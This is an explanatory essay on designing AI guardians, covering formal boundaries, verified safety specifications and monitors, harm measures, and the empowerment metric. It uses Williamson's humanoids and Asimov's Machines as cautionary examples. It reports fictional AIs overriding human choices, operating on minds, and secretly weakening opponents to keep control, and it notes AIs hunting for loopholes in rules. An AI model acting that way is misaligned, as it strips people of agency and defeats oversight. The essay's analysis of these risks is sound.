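Suppose an AI looks after Maria, who lives alone in a city where a dangerous virus is spreading. It orders her food, runs her ventilation, advises her and arranges her medical care. Its designers could tell it to stop things from breaking into her body and mind, to satisfy a short list of conditions, or to avoid harming her. These instructions sound similar but would lead the AI to act quite differently.

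### Defending a boundary

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks living things have boundaries that an AI could learn to respect. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a country has a border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides the world at each moment into four parts. For a person, the *viscera* V are everything inside the boundary, such as organs and thoughts. The *passive boundary* P is the part of the boundary that the outside mostly controls, such as the eyes and ears. The *active boundary* A is the part that the person mostly controls, such as the hands and voice. The *environment* E is everything else.

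A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that screens a system off from its surroundings. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Maria's boundary is roughly a Markov blanket if the world affects her only through her senses and she affects the world only through her actions. Critch measures how far the inward half of this fails by *infiltration*, which is

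I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where the primes mark the next moment. I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. He also defines *exfiltration*, a leak in the other direction, as when someone reads Maria's mind without waiting for her to speak.

Suppose the virus is in the air of Maria's lift on half of all days, and she can't tell which. If it is there, she has a 50% chance of catching it. Knowing whether the virus was there would provide about 0.31 bits of information about whether she gets infected. If a mask cuts that chance to 10%, the figure falls to 0.05 bits. A neighbour who warns her about the virus also affects what she does next, but the warning reaches her through her ears, so it isn't infiltration.

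Chris Lakin has built a safety proposal on this idea. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin suggests that preserving people's boundaries might account for much of their safety, though not all of it. The proposal is attractive because the AI would only have to know where Maria's boundary lies, not work out what she wants.

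Bits are a poor measure of danger. A virus that gives Maria a mild cold can carry as many bits as one that kills her. If the virus is in the lift every day without fail, infiltration falls to zero, because no one learns anything new from finding it there.

### Viruses, arguments and bad air

Infiltration also depends on what counts as Maria's senses. If P includes the lining of her nose, the virus enters through P, and there is hardly any infiltration. Almost everything that enters a body, including a bullet, passes through its surface first.

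David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad, explained in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that boundaries divide up a causal model of the world rather than physical space. In an ordinary model of Maria, the world reaches her through sights, sounds, food and so on. An action pierces her boundary if it makes that model predict her less well than a model in which the outside world affects her inside directly. By this definition, shooting Maria pierces her boundary but talking to her doesn't.

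Another commenter asked about cells, which generally let viruses in much as they let in nutrients. Critch's definition partly explains why only the virus violates the cell's boundary, because he requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. In his example, two single-celled creatures open their boundaries to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's because each is still following its own decision rule. Similarly, a cell that takes in sugar goes on following its rule, while one that takes in a virus starts making more viruses. But this difference appears only after the virus has entered, and a guardian has to recognise it before then.

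Persuasion is harder to handle, because people need to hear what others tell them. davidad thinks that neither ordinary speech nor taking advantage of someone's existing habits pierces a boundary. He thinks a stimulus far stronger than anything people normally encounter would, but he calls advertising a weak point, since its familiar methods are already bad. If the AI frightens Maria into staying indoors with a lurid account of the virus, that may not count as piercing her boundary. One remedy he mentions is to forbid superhuman AIs to communicate with people at all. That would stop the AI from manipulating Maria, but also from warning her that the tap water is unsafe.

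Some dangers can harm a person without crossing her boundary. A reader asked davidad about someone who destroys all of another person's food without touching her. He answered that this almost surely doesn't pierce her boundary, so an AI would also need a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water and keeping the atmosphere fit to live in. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that boundaries aren't sufficient for safety. A commenter there asks how much of a toxin one can give somebody before it becomes a violation. For example, every visitor breathes some carbon dioxide into Maria's flat. Doctors set limits by asking what dose does damage, which requires a standard of harm as well as a boundary.

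davidad was also certain that withholding a cure from a dying person doesn't pierce her boundary, since failing to help leaves things as they would have been anyway. An AI that only *respected* boundaries could therefore let Maria die of the virus with the right drug in the cupboard.

In *Protecting agent boundaries*, Lakin asks a guardian to do more. Like the city's garrison, the AI can act on the threat by cleaning the air, on its path by keeping infected visitors away, or on the charge by arranging a vaccination.

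A guardian that stopped every sharp object at the skin would prevent vaccinations and surgery, so it needs rules about consent. davidad hopes that "boundary protocols", another of Critch's ideas, could supply them, but he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. He has also reportedly said that boundaries would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which grows inside the boundary. On that view, the AI should clearly keep the virus out of Maria, but it is less clear what it may do once she is ill.

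### A short list of conditions

Boundaries are only one part of davidad's own plan. The plan relies on the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes. "Deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that some set of conditions that people can understand would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe if the world came close to meeting them all, and that meeting them is feasible with technology that science can reach.

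The two halves of the hypothesis, feasibility and sufficiency, are in tension. "Keep the virus out of Maria's flat" is feasible because the AI can seal the door, but it isn't sufficient because she would starve. Adding food to the list brings it closer to sufficient but makes it harder to satisfy. If each weekly delivery has a 0.1% chance of bringing in the virus, a year of deliveries has a 5% chance. A list that requires weekly food and a yearly risk below 1% can't be satisfied until somebody finds a safer way to deliver groceries.

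A commenter on the compilation doubted that any finite list of prohibitions could be enough. He imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people no longer know how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI has never crossed anybody's boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. A simpler fix is to require that people remain able to manage without the AI. That deals with this example, but there may be others it doesn't cover.

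davidad's plan also needs a way to check that an AI meets the conditions. He began developing one in the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA originally hoped to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of what another AI proposed to do and let it act only within agreed limits.

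For Maria, engineers would begin with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the virus spreads, how air moves through her building and how the illness develops. They would then write a *specification* of which results are acceptable. The AI would propose a plan with a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the plan meets the specification in the model. The barrier functions that kept the cart away from the cliff can serve as certificates. Finding one may take an enormous search, but a small program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Once the plan was running, a monitor would compare events with the model, and a simple backup controller could take over if the two diverged.

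The outcomes an AI would have to control depend a lot on its specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Suppose Maria has a 2% chance of dying if the AI does nothing, and the specification lets it add at most 0.1 percentage points. An AI that does nothing meets this specification because it adds no risk, but Maria's risk stays at 2%. To get protection, the designers would have to require something like a total risk below 0.5%, and there might be no plan that achieves it.

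The proof also applies only to the model. If the engineers assume that the virus falls to the floor within minutes, but it hangs in the air for hours, the AI can prove that Maria is safe and still give her the disease. The programme's models are meant to handle unknowns that nobody can put a probability on, so a proof might cover every rate of transmission within some range, but it couldn't cover a route of transmission missing from the model.

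The programme is no longer trying to build this whole system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that he had cancelled a phase in which a team would have developed specialised AI for it, because general models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities by default. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he is now a technical adviser.

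By May 2026, according to Ammann, the programme had moved the £18 million meant for that phase into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now emphasises making society resilient more than it did. It will start with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Epidemiology is on its list of possible applications, but that work aims to make scientific models easier to inspect and doesn't include a certified AI that acts on its own.

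The best evidence for the approach also comes from software. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Engineers can describe exactly what a piece of code does, but they can't describe an epidemic that precisely, let alone Maria.

### Measuring harm

Another approach is to define harm directly and tell the AI not to cause it. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed a definition in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). They compare what happened to a person after an action with what would have happened to the same person after some default action, such as doing nothing. In simplified form, the harm is

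h = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)).

Here y is the actual outcome, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Each y\* is an outcome the default might have led to, and P(y\*) is its probability given what actually happened. The maximum sets benefits to zero, so helping one patient can't cancel the harm to another.

Suppose the virus kills 20% of untreated patients and the rest recover fully. A drug cures 95% of patients and leaves the other 5% alive but with a permanent injury. Let U be 1 for a full recovery, 0.6 for life with the injury and 0 for death. If the injury is equally likely whether or not a patient would have died without the drug, 1,000 patients divide up as follows.

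| Without the drug | With the drug | Patients | Harm to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | 760 | 0 |
| Recovers | Injured | 40 | 0.4 |
| Dies | Recovers | 190 | 0 |
| Dies | Injured | 10 | 0 |

The drug injures 50 people but harms only 40, because the other ten would have died without it. The total harm is therefore 40 × 0.4 = 16, or 0.016 per patient. If Maria is among the injured, nobody can know whether she would have died without the drug. She had an 80% chance of recovering without it, so the harm to her under the formula is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

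The drug raises the average value of U from 0.8 to 0.98, so an AI that maximized only the average would use it. Richens, Beard and Thompson suggest subtracting λ times the harm from a score like U, where λ sets how strongly the AI avoids doing harm. With λ above 11.25, the AI would withhold the drug from everyone, letting 200 people in every 1,000 die to avoid injuring 40.

A smaller λ can also have odd effects. Imagine a second drug that injures nobody, saves nine in ten of those who would have died, and does nothing for the rest. Its average is also 0.98 and its harm is zero, so an AI with any λ above zero prefers it. But 20 patients in 1,000 die on the second drug and none die on the first, so many patients would choose the first.

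To calculate the harm, the AI also needs a causal model of how the drug and the disease work, because a medical trial doesn't provide enough information. A trial can show that 5% of treated patients suffer the injury, but not which of them would have recovered without the drug. The same results are consistent with no harm, if all the injured patients would otherwise have died, and with harm of 0.02 per patient, if they would all have recovered.

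The choice of default affects the measured harm even more. If the default is doing nothing, an AI that withholds the drug does no harm, as davidad concluded about the withheld cure. If the default is giving the drug, withholding it does an average harm of 0.196.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern dealt with this differently in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes a worse outcome instead of a better one, and that outcome is also worse than a *default utility*, a baseline level of welfare. If the baseline for a patient in Maria's city is ordinary medical care, an AI harms her if it lets her die with the drug in the cupboard, but not if it fails to buy her a piano. But somebody still has to set the baseline, and an epidemic may change what counts as ordinary care.

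Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also use a richer account of causation, which helps when a backup would have led to the same outcome, like the wall behind the fielder. Suppose the AI sends Maria an infected carer, and an infected neighbour would otherwise have come round and given her the same illness. If we only compare this with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, we find no harm, because Maria gets ill either way. But their account lets us hold fixed the fact that the neighbour actually stayed at home. Maria would then have stayed well without the carer, so the AI made her ill.

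### What the ants couldn't ask for

All these proposals depend on someone being able to describe what matters. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, doubts that people could do this for an AI as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. No human can give an example of something humans can't conceive of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* he imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants.

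In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do because they have never studied disease. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. The ants can't form the idea of an anteater farm. Later humans identify the disease as a fungus. Some are allowed only to give the ants information, which doesn't help because ants can't understand infection. Others are allowed only to do things an ant would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

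The ants have trouble with the fungus partly because they limited the humans to actions that ants understand. If they had specified the result they wanted, such as a living colony, the humans could have used the drug. People have often protected themselves this way without understanding the threat. In 1377, the city of Ragusa made travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering, five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium. Under the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, people must understand the conditions an AI has to meet, but not everything it does to meet them.

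Protecting boundaries requires even less of the charge, since even an ant has a boundary without needing the concept of one. Critch hopes that his principles will apply across species. Human designers would still have to build the idea of a boundary into the AI, and they might draw Maria's in a place that fails to protect her from some danger they can't imagine.

Conitzer's later memoirs are harder to answer. In one, the humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, but they can't take the ants into space because that would mean changing the hill. This leaves open whether the ants would have wanted to go. In another, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and its members disagree. Definitions of harm face the same problem because U has to assign a value to every outcome. Suppose the AI could make Maria immune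 to all viruses by changing how her mind works in a way that no human concept describes. We can't use the formula to determine whether that would harm her until someone assigns the outcome a value, and Maria has no basis for choosing one.

The analogy may exaggerate the gap. Conitzer considers whether an AI could become smarter than people in every way while people could still understand everything it did, given enough effort and help. He doubts this, but if it were true, Maria could at least ask for an explanation before deciding. He also allows that people might settle for protection of the Ant Hill kind. Such protection would be a considerable success for a guardian whose job is safety.

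### What happens to everything else

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that when a machine optimises for some variables, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose Maria's AI has £100 a week to spend on cleaner air, better food and heating, but is told only to minimise her risk of infection. It will spend everything on air filters, even if the last pound reduces her risk by one in a billion. Since any visitor might be infected, it will also try to keep all visitors away.

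It helps to give the AI a limit on risk instead of telling it to minimize risk. If each visit to a woman carries a 0.2% risk and the AI must keep her monthly risk from visits below 1%, she can have five visits a month, and the AI has no reason to cut them further. But the AI usually has some other goal. If it has to save money within its limits, and those limits don't cover the temperature of her flat, it may leave her cold all winter.

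Under the boundary approach, the designers don't have to list everything inside Maria, because the AI has to leave all of it alone. Variables outside her can still go to extremes, so davidad adds food, water and a livable atmosphere. A hostile AI could also look for gaps. One commenter on Lakin's proposal imagined someone creating minds that the victim would care about and hurting them without the victim's knowledge. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* argues that closing every gap people can find wouldn't protect a person from a clever AI that wanted to hurt them. It therefore proposes extending a person's boundary to cover whether such an AI adopts any preferences about them at all.

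davidad's answer is to limit the job. He would keep a superintelligent AI in a box and take from it only plans for bounded tasks over a fixed period, with proof that they meet the safety conditions. An AI that only has to get Maria through one winter has less time and less reason to push anything to an extreme. But a proof about one winter says nothing about the following spring. A disinfectant that keeps the virus out of her flat until March could still be building up in the groundwater.

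A penalty for harm protects only what U includes. If U leaves out loneliness, the AI can isolate Maria completely without harming her by its own measure. Designers could instead penalise any large change from the default, which would also protect things nobody had thought to list. But ending an epidemic is also a large change, so a strong enough penalty would stop the AI from doing that.

Unlike the ants, Maria can add to the list herself. If her flat is cold or she misses her friends, she can say so, and the AI can fix the problem while the loss is still small. She can't complain about a chemical that will damage her liver in ten years, so the AI would have to test for that before using the chemical.

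## Does protecting people require controlling the people themselves?

Maria's AI can clean her air, check her visitors and keep the right drug in the cupboard, but she can still refuse to take it. She can also smoke, go to a crowded party or stand on a wobbly chair. In most years more people die worldwide by suicide than by homicide, and smoking kills millions more. A guardian that had to keep all harm away from Maria would therefore have to control her as well as her surroundings.

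City guards mostly avoid this problem because their job is to stop raiders, and nobody expects them to stop citizens from drinking. An AI ordered to protect people might have no such limit. The American writer Jack Williamson imagined what could follow in "With Folded Hands", a story published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947.

### The perfect mechanicals

Underhill sells clumsy household robots in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop selling "humanoids", sleek black machines whose motto, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One enormous brain on a distant planet controls them all.

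The humanoids take over politely. They offer every home a free trial and ask owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his humanoid tells him he no longer has to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, refuses Underhill a new loan and demands that he repay the old ones. When Underhill tells a humanoid that he prefers to run his own business and take care of himself, it answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

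On his way home, Underhill is so angry that he drives through a stop light. A humanoid catches up with him and says that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that nobody will need a police force once the humanoids supervise everyone completely.

They go on to forbid much more than driving. In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) recounts that they won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. According to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, the book that grew out of the story, they end up banning anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

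The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who can't bear this. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. He built them after a war destroyed his planet and has been running from them for decades. He and Underhill try to destroy the central brain and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up happy, with no memory of his past. Then they drive Underhill home, and he sits with folded hands because they have left him nothing to do.

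### What the instruction leaves out

The humanoids follow the Prime Directive, which sets no lower limit on harm and makes no exception for risks that people choose to take. None of them malfunctions or has a secret goal. Suppose a woman has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious burn each time she cooks dinner. If she cooked every night, she could expect one such burn in about 270 years, and most people would call that safe. But a humanoid can cook without risking anyone, so letting her cook adds a little danger, and the Prime Directive gives the humanoid nothing to weigh against that danger. Her freedom and her pleasure in cooking count only if losing them is also a harm.

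The humanoids do care about unhappiness, which they claim to have eliminated on many planets. This makes matters worse, because a guardian that cares about how people feel, but not about how they came to feel that way, can do its job by changing the people. A man who is miserable because he has lost his business would feel better if he got it back or if a surgeon removed his wish to have it. The surgery is safer, because he could lose the business again.

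Williamson's robots take away all meaningful freedom of choice, even though their motto includes the word "obey". Stoddard compares the motto with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his own stories. Asimov's robots may not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. They must obey people unless that conflicts with preventing harm, and they must preserve themselves unless that conflicts with either of the other duties. Stoddard argues that Williamson and Asimov started from the same basic rules, though Asimov's robots mostly make life better. He reads both as pictures of government, Asimov's by a writer who liked economic planning and Williamson's by one who feared it.

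Both sets of robots put preventing harm above obedience. This works well enough if harm is rare, because most orders then don't risk any. But almost everything people want to do carries some small risk, so a robot that obeys only when nobody could get hurt will refuse nearly every order that matters to the person giving it.

A guardian with this duty also has a reason to stay in power. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", giant computers called Machines run the world economy. They deliberately make small errors that reduce the wealth and influence of executives who oppose them. The Machines have concluded that people are better off with them in charge, so they treat weakening their opponents as a way to protect people. Williamson's humanoids could reason in the same way about Sledge. If he destroyed their central brain, billions of people would go back to activities the humanoids consider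 dangerous, such as cooking and driving.

John Stuart Mill proposed in *On Liberty* (1859) the narrower rule that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. In his example, a bystander sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the man, the bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge is risky and chooses to cross anyway, the bystander should let him cross.

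A humanoid that followed Mill's rule would warn Underhill's wife about the kitchen knife and then let her use it. It would still stop Underhill from driving through a red light, because he could kill someone else. If humanoids drove much more safely than people, it might even forbid people to drive at all, so the rule could leave a guardian with a lot to control.

A guardian might also want to change the people who are likely to hurt others. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, ask whether an AI that reliably followed human values would eventually have to police them. They note that, for safety's sake, we want machines to be ethically superhuman, aiming higher than many of us do some of the time. Such a machine would be awkward to live with if it held us to the same standard. But an AI can hold itself to high standards without enforcing them on everyone else, just as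 a vegetarian can live with people who eat meat.

### A clever guard is a clever thief

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus tells Socrates that a just man is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates argues that a boxer who is good at blocking punches is also good at landing them, and that whoever knows best how to protect people from a disease also knows best how to give it to them secretly. He concludes that a clever guardian of anything is also a clever thief of it, so a just man who is good at guarding money must be good at stealing it.

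Polemarchus doesn't know what to say. We can't tell from a guard's skill how the guard will use it, though the argument doesn't prove that guards steal, and Socrates doesn't believe that justice is a kind of theft. An AI that could recognise every way of starting a pandemic would know how to start one. An AI that knew Maria well enough to talk her out of every foolish decision could probably talk her into foolish decisions too.

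In Book III of the Republic, Plato argues that the city's rulers should be not only skilled but also the people who care about the city most. People care most about what they love, and they are most likely to love something if they believe its interests are the same as their own. Plato would test candidates from childhood with fears and pleasures to see which ones held on to this belief about the city.

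Even then he doesn't rely on love alone. He compares the soldiers to a shepherd's dogs, which may attack the sheep if hunger or bad habits make them behave like wolves. To keep them loyal, he would give them a careful education, house them together as in a camp, and forbid them to own gold or more property than they need.

The love Plato wanted guardians to have for their city might be hard to find in an ASI. Soldiers who let their city burn lose their own homes, but an ASI might lose nothing if humanity died out, unless its designers had made it depend on people. The designers would find it harder to copy Plato's ban on guardians owning property, because an ASI with very few resources could do little to protect people.

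### The kind master

A guardian that never steals anything may still have too much power over its charge. Philip Pettit built a theory of political freedom on this idea in *Republicanism* (1997). He gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave can do whatever he likes, but only as long as the master allows it, so he has good reason to watch the master's moods and keep him pleased.

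Pettit says that one person *dominates* another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer to anyone for it. On his account, the power itself is a wrong, even if the person who has it is always kind.

By this standard, the humanoids would dominate Underhill even if they let him drive his car and keep his shop. The same is true of a tolerant ASI that could overrule anyone on Earth but chose not to. A guardian that has to guarantee safety needs the power to stop any of its charges from doing anything that might turn out to be dangerous, so it is bound to dominate them unless they can hold it to account.

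Pettit thinks people can have power over others without dominating them. The police and tax collectors interfere with people, but they don't necessarily dominate anyone if the law limits what they can do, courts can overrule them and voters can change the law. People can also ask for interference. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. They restrain him completely for an hour or so, but on his own instructions. Maria could similarly ask her AI to hide her cigarettes for a month.

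An accountable AI guardian would have to let people question and overrule its decisions, and switch it off. This is hard to arrange if the AI is stronger than everyone else. If it could ignore a court's order but chooses to comply, people are again relying on its kindness.

An off switch is also dangerous, because a fool or an enemy might use it. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of turning against people, and the switch would stop it four times out of five. The switch would cut the risk by four percentage points. If only safety mattered, people should want the switch as long as the chance of someone causing a disaster by misusing it is below 4%. People who agree with Pettit might accept a somewhat higher chance, because the switch also makes them freer.

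### Jim's television

A guardian's desire for people's lives to go well can conflict with a desire to respect them. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* is named after an imaginary AI that only wants to fill the universe with paperclips and would kill us for our atoms. He points out that an AI that only wanted to maximise pleasure would do the same, because human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure. So a nicer goal isn't enough, and the AI would also have to be nice to *us*, by which Carlsmith means giving some weight to what others want because they want it.

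Carlsmith uses "meddling preferences" to mean preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. One of his examples is Jim, who sits at home watching trashy television in a drunken haze, though he would get much more pleasure from Mozart. A guardian that cares only about outcomes has a reason to intervene, while one that respects Jim's boundaries will leave him alone. Boundaries in this sense are a matter of rights and responsibilities, unlike the technical boundary that researchers tried to draw around Maria.

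Respect for boundaries has limits. Parents may not torture their children in their own living room, and other countries may sometimes cross a border to stop a genocide. Carlsmith observes that the person who crosses a boundary in such cases is often stopping someone else from violating another boundary inside it. He expects new cases if people become able to use their home computers to create minds that can suffer. But he thinks that if a traveller found a planet of peaceful aliens who felt no pain and made only paperclips, the traveller should mostly leave them alone, however dull the planet was.

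This rules out most of what the humanoids do. It helps less with Jim if he is drinking himself to death, since nobody is violating his boundaries. Carlsmith accepts that preventing harm and suffering can justify crossing a boundary, but if any harm is enough, the humanoids' control would be justified again.

Children raise a different difficulty, because good parents regularly overrule them. Parents make their daughter eat vegetables, go to school and have her vaccinations, and we would think badly of them if they never did. To distinguish this from abuse, we have to ask whether the outcome is good for her. An adult with severe dementia may need similar care. So a guardian that protects everybody can't rely on boundaries alone. It could still assume by default that adults run their own lives, and require strong evidence before making an exception.

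Carlsmith also imagines a group of people who love paperclips and gradually become more powerful than everyone else put together. They do it honestly, through hard work and deals that benefit both sides, and he supposes we somehow know that they will keep respecting everyone's rights. He thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if they turned nearly all the universe's resources into paperclips, but he considers this very different from murdering everyone and taking their things.

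Pettit would object much sooner, because once nobody could stop the paperclip-lovers, everyone else would be living in their own homes only by permission, even if that permission never ended. The humanoids gained much of their power through free trials and signed contracts. People agreed to each step, but that doesn't show they can still say no at the end.

### What care adds

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that people won't be able to keep control of machines much smarter than themselves by dominating them. The only example he could think of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wanted AIs that would keep caring about people even when they no longer had to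 obey them.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference. She preferred to aim for AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. Her objection has some force, because Hinton's comparison makes people the babies. A baby controls its mother only because she cares about it, and only in the ways her care allows. It can make her get up at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives.

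Care does provide something the humanoids' instruction lacked. Someone who loves Maria cares about her for her own sake, and so has a reason to notice if she is safe but miserable. They would be horrified at operating on her brain to stop her complaining. But love can also make a guardian more controlling. Williamson said in an interview that the feeling behind his story probably came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where the adults were so afraid for him that he felt trapped by people he loved.

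In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick discusses the temptation to control the people one protects. She describes mothering as work that men can do too. A mother has to keep her child alive, help it grow, and raise it to be someone other people can accept. These demands often conflict. Keeping a child out of trees prevents falls, but it also keeps the child from learning to climb.

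Ruddick thinks a mother should resist the temptation to control everything that could affect her child's safety, though she understands the wish, because the world is dangerous and the child is small. She recommends the virtue of humility, which means accepting that one can't completely control the world or the child, while continuing to protect the child. A humble mother still holds her son's hand near a busy road, but she doesn't keep him indoors throughout his childhood to avoid traffic.

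Ruddick's account suggests that Hinton's proposal would need an AI that wants people to grow as well as stay alive. Instincts aimed only at keeping people alive might produce something like the humanoids. For a parent, helping a child grow usually means becoming less necessary. An AI would find it harder than a parent to tell when to let go, because children eventually catch up with their parents and people might never catch up with an ASI. But adults can run their own lives without being as clever as everyone who advises them.

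Caring about the right outcomes may also be less reliable than refusing to do certain things. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that if an enormously powerful AI pursues a long-term goal for the world, even a small mistake in the goal, such as a slightly wrong idea of human safety, could ruin everything. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and reject any opportunity to seize control, whatever they think the results would be. If such an AI has odd ideas about what is good for Maria, she can ignore its advice.

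An AI that won't seize control even to save people will sometimes fail to save them. Forbidding it to seize control may also not work. Carlsmith grants that an AI with strong goals might look for the nearest strategy that its rules don't forbid, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on the self-restraint of alien minds cleverer than ours. But he also doubts that handing the world to a perfectly benevolent AI dictator would clearly be ideal, even if we knew how to build one.

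### Keeping people's options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a different aim in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). Instead of trying to keep people in a particular state, such as safe or happy, a robot could try to preserve their ability to affect what happens to them. *Empowerment* measures this ability in bits. It is

max I(A ; S′),

where A is the action a person chooses, S′ is the state that the person later observes, and I again counts the bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person might choose among the available actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is just the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different results the person can bring about.

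Suppose Underhill can be in any of eight places an hour from now. He can walk to his kitchen, bedroom, workshop or garden, or drive to his office, the bank, the drugstore or a bar. His empowerment over that hour is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the humanoids take away his car, he has four places left, or 2 bits. If they take him home no matter where he asks to go, his choice makes no difference to where he ends up, so he has 0 bits, the same as if he were dead.

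An AI that wanted to keep Underhill's empowerment high would therefore have reason to keep him alive and to leave his doors unlocked. It would gain nothing by operating on his brain to make him content, because empowerment doesn't depend on what he wants.

The AI would still have to weigh freedom against danger. Suppose it adds up his bits over the next 10,000 days, about 27 years, and he will drive every day if he has the car. If driving has a one in a million chance of killing him each day, he can expect a total of about 29,850 bits with the car and 20,000 without it, so the AI lets him drive. It would take the car away only if the daily risk were above about one in 11,400. Unlike the Prime Directive, this rule allows small risks, because it counts having fewer choices as a loss even when he is safe.

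A humanoid chauffeur that took Underhill wherever he liked would give him all 3 bits with less risk. The AI might therefore forbid him to drive after all, even if he enjoyed driving, as long as the chauffeur obeyed him. Salge and Polani measure this obedience separately, by how much the person can influence what the robot does. They also want the robot to maintain its own empowerment, which gives it a reason to look after itself. These measures roughly correspond to Asimov's three duties, but the robot has to balance them, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

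A bigger problem is that empowerment counts every difference equally. Ten light switches can be set in 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits, so by this measure Underhill would have more influence in a cell with ten switches than in Two Rivers. Designers can tell the robot to ignore the lights, but then they have to say which differences matter, and Ashby's law led to the same question.

People's options can also conflict. A key to every house in town would let Underhill go many more places, but his neighbours could no longer keep him out. A robot that served only him might make him that key, but one that served the whole town would need some rule for sharing out power, much as the law gives people control over their own homes but not each other's.

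### Telling somebody else

A guardian that notices a person in danger may be able to tell someone else instead of taking control. Chatbot companies face this choice when a user writes about suicide. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Automated systems checked the teenager's conversations for signs that the teenager might be thinking of self-harm. If they found any, a small team of trained people reviewed the case and, if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress, alerted the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alert didn't let the parent read the whole conversation.

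This takes much less control than the humanoids would want. The company has to scan many conversations, but it acts on few of them and doesn't confine anyone. The parent, who knows the teenager and is in the same house, decides what to do next.

The review matters because serious danger is rare. Suppose a company monitors a million teenagers in a month and 500 of them are in acute danger. If its software flags 90% of those 500 and 0.5% of the others, it will flag 450 teenagers who need help and about 5,000 who don't. If the reviewers then keep all the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones, parents get 450 justified alerts and about 250 mistaken ones. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and thought this better than staying silent.

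A false alarm can do more harm than causing an awkward conversation. Some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and an alert may put them in more danger. Others may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know it might alert a parent, and may not confide in anyone else. The company's count of alerts won't show how many teenagers the alerts helped or how many stopped confiding in the chatbot. To find that out, researchers would have to compare what happens to similar teenagers with and without the alerts, including those who never trigger one.
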